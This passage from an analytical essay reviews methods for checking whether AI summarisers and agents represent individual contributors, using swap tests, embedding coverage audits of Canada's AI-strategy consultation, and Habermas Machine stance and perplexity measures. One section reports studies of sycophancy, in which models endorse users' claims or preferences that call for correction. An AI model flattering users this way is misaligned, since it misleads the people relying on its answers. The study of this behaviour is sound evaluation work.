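| None, in the model trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The usual test compares results with the user's own history to results with a random user's, and here the gap is 10.1 points. But results with the user's own history are only 2.3 points better than those from a model trained to work without any history. Most of the gap therefore comes from the wrong history making results worse.

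A random swap also changes the subject matter. When Romanova and colleagues supplied only the six category labels, with no article text, the gap between a user's own history and a random user's was still 8.7 points, or 86% of the original. Against the closely matched history the advantage was 0.9 points, and one of their two uncertainty calculations could not rule out zero. For users who were not in the training data, their own history still beat a random one by 7.9 points, but it beat a similar user's by only 0.65, with an interval from −1.1 to 2.2. The usual test, a random swap, would have suggested strong personalisation for these users, even though the model had learned little about them beyond their topics.

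The difference between the two tasks may explain why similar strangers did the most harm in one study and random strangers did the most in the other. A news category depends mostly on topic, so a similar reader's history contains much of what the model needs, but what persuades someone doesn't depend mostly on topic. A consultation is probably closer to the persuasion task, because Ben and Farida can both write about kerbs and shopfronts and still disagree about the closure. The best stranger for testing Ben's agent is therefore someone who writes about the same things but takes a different position. If the stranger agrees with Ben, the statement should stay much the same, and the council can't tell from a score near zero whether the agent uses Ben's views.

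Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used whole-profile swaps to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users or go along with their views. They counted "inappropriate agreement", meaning that the model endorsed or let pass a claim that called for correction or qualification. They designed each of their 3,298 test messages to elicit such agreement for one particular fictional user. Across 14 models, placing that user's profile just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from a baseline of about 22%. The profile of a very different user raised it by 0.35 points, indistinguishable from zero. The effect of the intended user's profile ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, so the average is a poor estimate of the effect on any one assistant.

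A long history of the user's own chats raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 points, and a stranger's chats raised it by 2.2. The 0.5-point difference is small but statistically reliable. An equally long exchange about science, mathematics and code lowered the rate by 1.5 points, so length did not cause the increases. Personal conversations seem to make models more agreeable, whether or not they are the user's own.

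Romanova and colleagues' criticism also applies to the profile result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built each message around one user and chose a stranger who differed from that user as much as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and ethnicity. The stranger's profile was probably often unrelated to the message, so some of the 6.6-point gap between the two profiles may reflect relevance to the message rather than a response to the individual. A stranger interested in the same subject would be a harder test.

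### Reversing one stated preference

A tester can avoid most of these problems by reversing one opinion in a profile and keeping the rest the same. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, using questions on which a model should stay neutral but might lean towards the user's preference. When they changed a user from favouring A to favouring B, 94.8% of the responses switched sides.

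They also took 1,000 queries that had already produced sycophantic answers and ran them under 20 personalisation conditions. For 57.8% of the queries, at least three-quarters of the user profiles triggered sycophancy, and they call this a generic tendency. Only 5.5% were profile-specific, meaning no more than a quarter of the profiles triggered it. The other 36.7% were mixed. Since every query in the sample had already produced sycophancy once, these figures do not show how common it is in general.

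An assistant that always sides with the user shows how the answers can depend so heavily on the profile while so few cases are specific to one. If Ben's profile says that he opposes the closure, the assistant advises against it, and if the profile says that he supports it, the assistant advises in favour. Reversing the preference always flips the answer. But the assistant would also take a side if it were given any other resident's profile, so its behaviour is generic.

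A flip rate near 95% is therefore strong evidence that the model used the stated preference, but poor evidence that it used anything else about the person, because a system that copied one line of the profile and ignored the rest would do just as well.

### Changing one attribute

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, changed people's attributes rather than their opinions. They gave 37 models profile cards describing real Lithuanian employees and asked each model to answer a 68-question survey about work as each employee. The cards listed facts such as age, sector and length of service, but none of the employees' survey answers. The researchers then changed one field, either role (manager or not), education or gender, and ran the survey again for the same 100 people.

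For each person, Δ is the change in score after the swap. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė report two effect sizes:

d_z = mean(Δ) / SD(Δ)

shift = mean(Δ) / SD of the scores among real employees

SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Both formulas have the same numerator, but d_z divides it by how much the changes vary from card to card, and the shift divides it by how much real people differ.

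| Field changed | Average size of d_z | Average shift, in human SDs | Average difference between real groups, in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 1.07 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.17 | 0.06 | None detected |

The noise floor is the average d_z from repeated runs on unchanged cards, which was about 0.09, ignoring sign. This is close to the value expected by chance for 100 people, √(2/π)/√100 ≈ 0.08, and it would be lower with a larger sample. The 0.06 shift for gender is not a d_z, so it can't be compared with this floor. The d_z for gender averaged 0.17, about twice the floor, although it was below the floor for seven of the 37 models.

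The researchers warn that d_z can be large when very little has changed. Because d_z divides the mean change by the SD of the changes, a small change that is nearly the same for everyone gives a large value. Suppose one swap raises four people's scores by 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The mean change is 0.125 and the SD is 0.05, so d_z is 2.5. Suppose a second swap changes the scores by 1.0, −0.4, 0.8 and 0.2. The mean change is 0.4 and the SD is 0.63, so d_z is only 0.63. If real people's scores have an SD of 0.8, the mean changes are 0.16 and 0.5 human SDs. The first swap has about four times the d_z of the second but moved the scores less than a third as far. In the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest d_z for gender, 0.40, but the gender swap moved its answers by only a tenth of a human SD.

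A tester can use d_z to check whether a model reacts at all, but needs the shift to judge whether the reaction matters.

### Replacing a member of a group

A tester can replace one person in a group decision with an agent and check whether the group still reaches the same result. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) defines representation this way. Its setting resembles the Habermas Machine's, in which an AI mediator drafts a statement and revises it after a group of three to five criticizes it. The researchers fine-tuned language models to write individual members' contributions and concluded that training such representatives is feasible.

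They argue that matching a person's words is the wrong standard for judging a representative. It is too strict, because an agent can phrase Ben's objection differently without affecting the outcome. It is also too lenient, because small differences in what the agent writes can build up over several rounds. They ask instead whether every member can expect the same payoff from the final outcome, where a payoff is a number for how well that outcome suits the member. In simplified notation,

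gap = max over mediators and payoff measures of L(payoffs with the person, payoffs with the agent)

where L measures the difference between two lists of payoffs. A smaller gap means a better representative.

Suppose that when Ben takes part himself, Asha, Ben and Carol would each rate the final statement 5. With Ben's agent in his place, Ben would rate the final statement 4.5, and Asha and Carol would still rate it 5. If L is the largest difference in any member's rating, the gap for this mediator is 0.5.

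That figure needs a comparison. If the mediator ignores everyone and returns its default statement, any agent, including Ben's, gets a perfect gap of zero. The definition guards against this by taking the worst case over a class of mediators, at least some of which presumably use the views they are given. A council with only one mediator lacks that protection, so it should also put a stranger's agent in Ben's seat. If the ratings then become 6, 3 and 6, the gap is 2, and the 0.5 for Ben's own agent is some evidence that it represents him. If the stranger's gap is also near zero, the seat has little or no influence, and the test can't show whether Ben's agent represents him.

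### Stereotypes and flattery

One objection to all of these designs is that an output can change when one person is swapped for another without representing that person's views. The model may write what it associates with bakers because the profile says "baker", or endorse an opinion in the profile because it tends to agree with users. In both cases the output changes by more than noise, and often enough in the right direction to score well.

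Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė check for stereotyping by comparing the shift in the models' scores with the difference between real groups. Changing the role moved scores by an average of 0.49 human SDs, close to the real difference of 0.46, so on average the models did not exaggerate what managers are like. The comparison for education is weaker, because only 15 of the 263 employees had secondary education. For gender, the models added a small effect that the human data do not support.

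This reply works for groups but not for individuals. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.46 SDs means that a randomly chosen manager scores above a randomly chosen non-manager only about 63% of the time. A model that moves every card by about half an SD therefore matches the group averages but is still wrong about many people. The right size for the shift is also uncertain, because the swap changes only the role, while real managers may also be older or have served longer. How much a person's own words add to such a label is a separate question.

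A better test for one person compares their statement with one written for someone who has the same label but a different view. Ben and Farida both run food shops on Mill Lane, but suppose Farida supports the closure because parents would linger over coffee. An agent relying on the label would write that both of them oppose it. Ben would then rate the two statements equally, for a score of zero, even though he might rate his own well above one written for Asha. The council could also reverse the stance in Ben's letter but keep the details that make the new stance unusual. If the letter now says that he supports the closure *despite* his morning deliveries, a faithful summary has to report both his support and the deliveries. A system that relies on stereotypes is likely to leave out the deliveries or say that he opposes the closure.

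Flattery needs a different check, because it works by repeating something the person has said. Zhang and colleagues built members' profiles from activity up to 2022 and tested the model on posts from 2023 and 2024, using the replies that the posters had marked as persuasive. Repeating a member's old opinions would not be enough to identify those replies. A council could similarly withhold one of Ben's interview answers and ask his agent to predict it. A summariser doesn't need this test, because its job is to report what Ben wrote, and its reader is the council, not Ben.

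Swapping one person for another can change an answer's illustrations without changing its substance. Wang and colleagues describe Claude Haiku 4.5 defining gross domestic product correctly for a retired police officer, then comparing it to crime statistics because of his career. A nurse's profile might have produced a comparison with hospital data. An embedding-based measure would detect the change, and some users might rate the answer as a better fit, even though the definition was the same. Testers should therefore compare the claims in the two outputs as well as their overall similarity.

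### When the answer should change

Whether an answer should change when one person is swapped for another depends on what makes it correct. If the council asks what Ben thinks of the closure, the correct answer depends on his views, so it should change when Farida takes his place. If Ben asks an assistant whether closing roads near schools reduces injuries, the correct answer depends on the evidence, so Farida should get the same one. Write y(q, i) for the correct answer to question q when person i supplies the input. Replacing i with j should move the output from y(q, i) to y(q, j) and no further. For a factual question, the two are the same, so the ideal shift is zero. As far as the human data show, the ideal shift is also zero for the gender swap in the survey, even though the model is meant to represent someone there.

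Bhattacharjee and colleagues build this distinction into their measure. They count it against a model when it fails to challenge a claim that needs correction, but not when it affirms a valid claim or respects a genuine preference. Wang and colleagues likewise accept that adapting to someone's emotional state may be welcome in a companion but out of place in a factual answer. They found that adding a user profile lowered accuracy on standard mathematics, common-sense and knowledge questions by up to 4.3 points, even though the correct answers did not depend on who the user was.

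The same sentence from a contributor may call for both kinds of treatment. Suppose Ben writes that closures like this one put bakeries out of business. The council's summary should report that a baker fears this, and should drop it if someone else's letter replaces his. If Ben asks an assistant whether the claim is true, he should get the same verdict as Asha, though the assistant might reasonably mention delivery permits. Some summaries both report what residents said and comment on whether it is correct. Before running a swap on one of these, the tester should mark which sentences report a view and which assert a fact. After the swap, the tester should count a change in the reported views as a success and a change in the asserted facts as an error.

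## The comparison view: measure how much of each contribution reaches the output

Exclusion tests and swaps both require running the system again. A council can do this with its own summariser, but someone checking a published summary usually can't. The supplier may have replaced the model since, and the officers who edited the draft would not edit it the same way twice. Comparing the output with the input needs only the contributions and the finished text, and it is practical to do for every respondent. Testing all 600 Greenwich respondents by exclusion would take 6,010 summaries of the whole consultation, whereas scoring 600 responses against a six-sentence summary takes 3,600 similarity calculations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

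A comparison also catches what people remove after the model finishes. If the model's draft mentions Ben's deliveries and an officer cuts the line, an exclusion test will still show that the model used his letter, even though councillors won't read about the deliveries.

These comparisons measure fidelity, which is how much of each contribution reaches the output. They do not directly show that the output depends on what residents said, because the default summary for Mill Lane would score well wherever residents held the usual opinions.

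### How the Canadian audit worked

In October 2025 the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) asked the public 26 questions about a national AI strategy. More than 11,300 people sent over 64,600 answers. According to ISED's report, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* (2026), four LLMs sorted the answers into themes, human reviewers checked the results, and staff then drafted the report, partly by paraphrasing or copying the models' text. ISED (2026) also published the answers as open data, which made an outside audit possible.

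Mahajan audited two of the report's eight topics, "education and skills" and "safe AI and public trust". The published summary of each is six sentences long. Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic into one text, then removed texts that were very short, in French, nearly identical to another or off topic. This left 2,496 texts on education and 2,757 on trust, with 2,392 people contributing to both.

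With eᵢ as the embedding of person i's text and sⱼ as that of summary sentence j, the person's coverage score is

c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Suppose the Mill Lane summary has two sentences, one about road safety and one about bus access.

| Letter | Similarity to safety sentence | Similarity to bus sentence | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Ben | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
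| Carol | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Mahajan counts a person as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the mean. Here the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the cut-off is 0.49, and Ben's score is below it.

The score depends only on the closest sentence, so it reflects just one match between a letter and the summary. Asha's 0.70 comes from her point about the bus, and it would be the same if the summary never mentioned that she supports the closure. If a letter made three separate points, the summary could omit two of them and the letter could still score fairly high.

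### Official summaries against random quotations

An average coverage of 0.51 is hard to interpret without a comparison. For a baseline, in the April 2026 version of the paper, Mahajan picked six participants at random, treated their texts as the summary, scored everyone against them, and repeated this 2,000 times.

| | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
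| Average coverage, six random participants | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Standard deviation across random draws | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Shortfall of the official summary | 9.1% | 8.0% |

Mahajan concluded that the summaries represented the public worse than a handful of randomly chosen participants would have.

That conclusion no longer holds. A later abstract of the paper by Mahajan compares the official summaries with random text of the same length and finds that the summaries had higher average coverage, though whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The April comparison probably favoured the random participants because their texts were longer. One participant's text could contain answers to three questions, and it was compared with a single sentence.

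The April figures were also less decisive than they looked. Both summaries scored about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. If the random draws follow a bell curve, about 35 of the 2,000 (nearly 2%) would score that low. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001, which would mean that at most one draw did.

Quotations may also have an advantage in style. Embeddings reflect wording as well as content, so Carol's "a car nearly hit my son" is probably closer to another parent's letter than to "residents cited road safety concerns", even though the official phrase covers both. Mahajan's methods include restyling the official summary and scoring it again to check for this, but the main text gives figures only for the other baselines. The reversal at equal length suggests that style alone was not enough to make random quotations score higher.

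Style could still raise the scores of quotations that an auditor has chosen carefully. The later abstract reports that extracts selected using some of the submissions covered the remaining submissions better than official summaries of the same length did, both on average and among the people with the lowest scores. This is fairer evidence that six sentences could have covered the submissions better. To find out how much of the improvement comes from style, an auditor could rewrite the extracts as official prose and score them again.

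The April version also used Wasserstein distance, which measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. If the participants are sand spread over a map, the six sentences are pits that each hold a sixth of the sand. Each way of moving all the sand into the pits gives an average squared distance travelled per grain. The Wasserstein distance is the square root of the smallest such average.

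Wasserstein distance can give a summary no credit for reporting a minority view, because each sentence must take an equal share of the residents. Suppose four residents are placed on a line from 0 (strongly against the closure) to 8 (strongly in favour), with three at 8 and one at 0. If the summary has one sentence at each position, every resident has a perfect match, so coverage is perfect. But each sentence has to take two residents, so one supporter must be moved from 8 to 0, and the distance is √(8²/4) = 4. A summary with both sentences at 8 would also get 4, because the one opponent would have to be moved from 0 to 8. With a smaller minority, a summary that reported the opponent's view would score worse than one that left it out.

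For education, the official summary's distance from the public was 0.706, compared with 0.671 for random participants, a gap of about 1.6 standard deviations. For trust, the distances were 0.684 and 0.665, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations, and many random draws were at least as far from the public as the official summary.

### Who gets the low scores

Mahajan's cut-off classed 16.9% of people as excluded on education and 15.3% on trust. These rates are very weak evidence about the summaries, because about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies more than one standard deviation below its mean. The rates at other cut-offs are also fairly close to what a bell curve would give.

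| Cut-off below the mean | Bell curve | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 30.9% | 31.8% | 26.4% |
| 1 standard deviation | 15.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

A cut-off that moves with the mean also can't show improvement. If the council rewrites its summary and all three residents' scores rise by 0.10, the cut-off does too, and Ben is still excluded. Mahajan offers the audit as a tool for revising drafts, so anyone using it that way should keep the first draft's cut-off for later drafts.

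The definition more or less determines how many people fall below the line, but not which people. Mahajan grouped texts with similar embeddings into clusters, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, named each cluster from the ten texts nearest its centre.

| Topic | Cluster | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through Transparency and Regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
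| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Education | Critique of Educational Technology Implementation | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in Society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic Education and Community Engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce Skills for Digital Economy | 335 | 0.0% |

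This is the strongest part of the audit because the definition does not require low scores to gather in particular clusters, the order of the clusters stayed the same at every cut-off, and the later abstract again singles out criticism of educational technology and distrust of oversight.

Mahajan is only partly right to read the pattern as the exclusion of dissent. On education, almost none of the sceptics were excluded. The trust topic also had a sceptical cluster of 415 people, "Scepticism towards AI trustworthiness". The rates Mahajan reports for five other trust clusters account for about 412 of the 422 excluded people, so at most about 10 of these sceptics (2.4%) were excluded. This is probably because the trust summary has a sentence about them, which reports strong scepticism towards generative AI and demands for strict regulation. The summaries seem to have included some kinds of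 criticism and missed others, such as the view that nobody can hold technology companies to account.

One row of the table is hard to explain. The trust summary opens with "Public trust in AI hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance", yet half of the cluster named "Trust through Transparency and Regulation" counts as excluded. Either the name describes the cluster badly, or the score wrongly counts people as excluded when the summary's first sentence states their main point. Reading a sample of the 126 responses would show which explanation is right.

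Writing style seems to matter less than the cluster does. Mahajan estimated its effects with a doubly robust method, which combines a model of who writes in a given way with a model of coverage, and needs only one of the two to be right. Being among the shortest fifth of responses lowered coverage by 0.039 on education and 0.037 on trust. Being unusual within one's own cluster lowered it by 0.010 and 0.006. Assertive wording, such as "must" or "essential", raised it by 0.023 and 0.025, and hedges such as "perhaps" or "I think" raised it by 0.003 and 0.014. (The paper's discussion says that direct language lowers coverage, but its own estimates show the opposite.)

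The distrust cluster's average score was 0.309, which is 0.22 below the topic average. That gap is about six times the effect of brevity, so short letters are unlikely to explain the cluster pattern. The brevity estimate is itself unreliable, because the method is meant to compare short responses with long ones that are otherwise similar, but word count is among the characteristics it holds constant.

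Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 fell below the cut-off on both, compared with about 54 expected if the two results were unrelated. Mahajan attributes the excess partly to how people write. People may also hold the same opinion on both topics, since someone who rejects AI in schools will often reject it elsewhere.

### Counting concepts

A summary can resemble a text in general meaning and still omit its ideas, so Mahajan also compared key phrases. A program extracted 30 phrases from each summary and more than 2,200 from the participants' texts on each topic. Precision is the share of the summary's phrases that participants also used, and recall is the share of participants' phrases that appear in the summary.

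| | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 76.7% (23 of 30) | 83.3% (25 of 30) |
| Recall | 13.2% (about 300 of 2,272) | 18.2% (about 412 of 2,265) |

Mahajan argues that fair compression would make the two figures roughly equal, and calls the gap inconsistent with good faith. The arithmetic doesn't support this. Suppose each summary phrase can match only one participant phrase, and there are m matches. Precision is then m/30 and recall is m/2,272, so

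recall = precision × 30/2,272 = precision × 0.013

Even a summary made up entirely of participants' phrases would have a recall of 1.3%.

The reported recall is ten times that, so one summary phrase must often have matched several participant phrases, as "AI literacy" might match both "AI literacy courses" and "teach AI literacy". On education, 23 summary phrases matched about 300 participant phrases, or about 13 each. If all 30 summary phrases had matched at that rate, precision would have been 100% and recall 17%, and the gap between them would have widened from 64 points to 83. Precision and recall would be equal only if each summary phrase matched about 76 participant phrases. The lengths of the two lists can therefore explain the whole gap, and almost any six-sentence summary would have a similar one.

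Recall would be more informative if it weighted each phrase by the number of people who used it. At present, an idea that 500 people raised counts the same as a turn of phrase from one letter.

A smaller exercise provides some better evidence of dilution. GPT-4o-mini compared 20 matched concepts per topic with the participants' originals and judged that the education summary had softened five of them and the trust summary four. These nine phrases were mostly about urgency, opposition and risk.

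The model also compared the stance of each summary sentence about education with that of the ten nearest participant texts. It rated four sentences as softer or more abstract than the participants' texts, one as aligned and one as a reversal. The sentence it called a reversal says that respondents valued critical thinking, ethical reasoning and interdisciplinary skills above narrow technical training. The nearest participants wanted the humanities and critical thinking to *replace* AI-focused training. The summary weakened their position, but both versions put critical thinking first, so "reversal" seems the wrong word. The model's ratings were fairly consistent across Mahajan's five runs, but that doesn't show they were correct. The runs on the topic of trust disagreed too much for Mahajan to use the results.

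### The department's account and a missing comparison

ISED does not appear to have replied to the audit, but its report contains a partial answer. ISED warns that its conclusions are "not relaying a granular view" of the consultation. A page of overall considerations, outside the two summaries that Mahajan scored, describes respondents as divided between optimism and scepticism and lists the critics' ethical, environmental and social objections. The summary on scaling up Canadian companies adds that scepticism "runs deep". Someone who rejects AI altogether might find their view on those pages even though their response scores below the cut-off against the trust summary. Scoring the responses against the whole report would show how often this happens.

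The department also claims a success rate of at least 90%, but for sorting responses into categories, which happens before any summary is written.

Canadian critics reached conclusions similar to Mahajan's by reading the documents. Geist, in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the reports of the government's 28 expert advisers with ISED's summary of them and found that the experts' disagreements about regulation had largely disappeared. Geist had asked two chatbots to list the experts' areas of disagreement, so the contrast may partly reflect different instructions. Attard-Frost, in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, objects that the report does not give the relative frequency of conflicting views. Coverage scores would not reveal this fault, because changing "many" to "a few" in the sentence about scepticism would probably change its embedding very little, even though a minister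 would learn something quite different.

The audit also lacks a default output, the comparison that bears most directly on whether ISED's system used the responses. The sentence "Public infrastructure must ensure equitable access to these opportunities" was among those with the weakest support in participants' texts. One of the three questions on that topic asked how Canada could "ensure equitable access to AI literacy", so a model could easily have written the sentence from the question alone. Similarly, the questions on trust mention frameworks, standards and regulations, and the trust summary recommends certification standards, audits and oversight bodies.

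An auditor could ask several models to write six sentences on each topic using only the questions, then score the real responses against those sentences. If the sentences covered participants as well as the official summary did, the summary's coverage would not be evidence that anyone's response had affected the summary. This test would cost very little because the questions and responses are public.

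### What the similarity scores can detect

Mahajan repeated the scoring with two other embedding models. The rank correlation with the original scores, which is 1 when two models put everyone in the same order, was between 0.665 and 0.857. In 86% to 91% of cases, the new models agreed with the original on whether a person was excluded. Much of this agreement could occur by chance, since two unrelated methods that each excluded 16% of people would agree 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² = 0.73). If each model excludes about 16%, 86% agreement means that only 56% of the people one model excludes are also excluded by the other, and 91% agreement raises this to 72%.

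The same clusters ranked lowest with every embedding model, so the audit can support claims about groups, but it is much less reliable for individuals. Mahajan's accompanying software includes a page where participants can check whether the summary represented them, and for many near the cut-off the answer would depend on which embedding model was used.

Negation is a more basic problem, because a text and its opposite can have very similar embeddings, as Blair, Procaccia and Tambe showed. Ben's letter could score well against a sentence saying that residents *support* the closure, if that sentence mentions deliveries. Mahajan accepts that a low score does not prove exclusion, because a summary may turn "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into a concern about job losses without excluding anybody. But Mahajan also assumes that anyone excluded will have a low score, which may not be true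 of a person whom the summary contradicts.

To test whether coverage scores reflect respondents' positions, an auditor can reverse the official summary. The auditor rewrites each sentence to assert the opposite, for example that respondents reject certification standards and independent audits, and then scores everyone again. If average coverage barely falls, the score is measuring topic and vocabulary rather than their positions. Mahajan suggests entailment-based measures as a complement. These assess whether one text supports or contradicts another, and they would have to pass the same reversal test.

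### Position scores in the Habermas Machine

Embeddings contain some information about stance, and it can be measured directly. Tessler and colleagues did this for the Habermas Machine, which drafts group statements and revises them after members' critiques. For each question, they drew a line in the embedding space from the "disagree" stance to the "agree" stance, then recorded where each opinion and each group statement fell along it. They call this the position component score, and it ignores everything else about the text.

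The scores of people's written opinions correlated at 0.64 with the positions those people gave on a rating scale. The line therefore captures stance, but accounts for only 41% of the variation in the ratings (0.64² = 0.41).

Tessler and colleagues found that 96% of group statements scored within the range of their group members' opinions. This test is rather easy to pass. If Ben is at −0.7, Asha at 0.6 and Carol at 1.0, any statement from −0.7 to 1.0 passes, including a bland default near zero. Errors in the individual scores probably make the test even easier by spreading out the measured opinions. About 77% of the groups' discussions began with some disagreement, and in most of those a noncommittal statement would have scored within the range.

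The researchers' estimate of how much weight each side received is more informative. They treated a statement's score as a mixture:

statement = w × (minority's score) + (1 − w) × (majority's score)

On Mill Lane the majority's average is 0.8 and Ben's score is −0.7. If the statement scores 0.3, then w = (0.8 − 0.3)/(0.8 + 0.7) = 0.33, which is Ben's share of a group of three. If a revision lowers the statement's score to 0.2, w rises to 0.4.

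Across the experiment, minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the initial statements, matching their share of the group, and rose to 0.36 (standard error 0.03) in the statements revised after critiques.

These weights are evidence against a default to neutral statements, because a system that always returned one would land about halfway between two equally firm sides, giving a weight near 0.5. They do not rule out a default that leans towards the popular answer, because that is also the majority's answer in most groups. The increase to 0.36 is consistent with the result of the critique-exclusion experiment, but Tessler and colleagues do not report weights for revisions made without critiques, so some of the increase may come from revision itself.

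Human judges, however, rated the Habermas Machine's statements as better than those of human mediators at capturing the majority's perspective, but found no reliable difference in whether the statements included the minority's. A single scale from against to for also can't represent people's reasons. If the statement replaced Ben's point about deliveries with a complaint about parking, it would lose his argument without changing the minority's weight.

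### The worst-served member

Averages can look healthy while one person gets nothing. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, therefore score a statement by the member it fits worst. They give a language model one person's opinion, ask for a statement that reflects it perfectly, and calculate how probable the model finds the actual group statement under that instruction. If the statement X has L tokens (words or parts of words) and pᵢ(t) is the probability of token t given person i's opinion and the tokens before it, that person's perplexity is

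PPLᵢ(X) = exp( −(1/L) Σ log pᵢ(t) )

A perplexity of 8 means the model was as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens at each step. Egalitarian perplexity is the highest perplexity in the group. If a statement gets 4 for Asha, 9 for Ben and 5 for Carol, its score is 9, and lowering Asha's perplexity wouldn't improve it.

Blair and Larson compared five ways of producing statements, using three questions and sets of opinions from the Habermas Machine's data.

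| Method | Average egalitarian perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the four most promising partial statements at each step | 2.87 |
| Lookahead search, which tries short continuations before choosing each token | 4.18 |
| Best of four ordinary drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted Llama model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

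The ranking is weak evidence that beam search serves the unhappiest member best. Beam search selects partial statements by egalitarian perplexity, so it should score best on that measure. The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote and scored the statements in the first four rows, while Chinchilla wrote those in the last. A model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to another model's, and Blair and Larson mention the different model as a possible reason for the 15.69.

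Blair and Larson also checked the probabilities against the judgements of 42 participants, who had each written an opinion on abortion and rated five statements. The correlation between probability and rating rose as the model received more of a person's opinion, but they describe it as somewhat low even with the full text.

Another weakness, which matters more for detecting defaults, is that generic prose can score well on egalitarian perplexity because it is predictable whatever opinion the model has been given. Suppose a platitude about road safety has a perplexity of 3 for each Mill Lane resident, and would also have 3 if the model had seen no opinion. A more specific statement has 6 for Asha, 8 for Ben and 6 for Carol, but 12 with no opinion. The platitude scores better on egalitarian perplexity because its highest perplexity for any resident is 3, compared with 8 for the specific statement.

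Dividing the perplexity without an opinion by the perplexity with it corrects this. The platitude then scores 1 for everyone, because nobody's opinion made it more likely. The specific statement scores 2 for Asha, 1.5 for Ben and 2 for Carol, so even Ben, the worst served, does better than under the platitude. Blair and Larson make essentially this comparison in another experiment, to check that a profile changes the probability of the right words. For example, telling the model that it was morning changed the relative probabilities of "spaghetti" and "pancakes" far more than it changed those of words elsewhere in the text.

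In a large consultation, the maximum would also need replacing. The worst-served of 600 respondents may have written about a different road, in which case no revision of the summary would improve the score. The average for the worst-served tenth of respondents would be more useful.

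## The participants' view: ask people whether the output represents them

One argument for letting contributors judge the output is that they know what they meant, which of their points mattered most to them, and whether a milder wording still makes the point. An embedding score can place Ben's letter close to a sentence that contradicts it, but Ben would see the mistake at once. Asha wrote that she wants the closure as long as the number 12 bus can get through. A reader could take her for a supporter with a suggestion, or for an opponent until the bus can get through, and only Asha can say which is right.

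When there are many contributors, they can also check a statement more easily than an outside rater can. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, point out that it is already hard to evaluate a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions, for instance to tell whether the model invented some of them. An outside rater would have to read all 1,000, while each contributor only has to compare the statement with their own opinion.

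Legitimacy is another reason to ask residents. The council will act on the summary as the residents' word, so they should be able to object to it. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, finds that recent critics of AI mediation often make this demand. They argue that participants must be able to trace, contest and reshape how the system represents them, as well as endorse a statement.

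The case is weaker for plain facts. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026), outside annotators who had the source text agreed closely on whether a summary contained the text's key facts (kappa 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They agreed less on whether the text supported the summary's facts (0.63). Software highlighted the most similar sentences for them, and they could consult several LLMs on hard cases, which probably raised their agreement. Still, a careful stranger can check whether the summary mentions Ben's deliveries, though Ben is needed to say whether it gives them the right weight.

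### The trial against human mediators

Tessler and colleagues used this kind of judgement to compare the Habermas Machine with human mediators. They recruited 439 people in 75 groups of about six and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members wrote their opinions, then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, with no round of critiques. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

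The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' averaged 105, but members still agreed more with the machine's after the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were not professionals, so the result is only weak evidence of how the machine would compare with an experienced facilitator.

The people rating these statements had contributed to them, as the participants' view requires. But they were asked "do you personally agree with this statement?", and Ben could agree with a statement that leaves out everything he wrote. A survey in the main experiments came closer to asking whether the statement represented them. In 66.6% of rounds, participants said that the final group statement expressed their current view best, and in 33.3% they chose their own original opinion. They also reported no change of view in 60.3% of rounds. If both figures cover the same rounds, then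 in at least 26.9% (66.6 + 60.3 − 100) someone whose view had not changed preferred the machine's wording to their own.

That is believable, because they had only five minutes to write. It also complicates using contributors to check accuracy, since a person may recognise their view in a statement that contains reasons they never gave, and be glad of those reasons.

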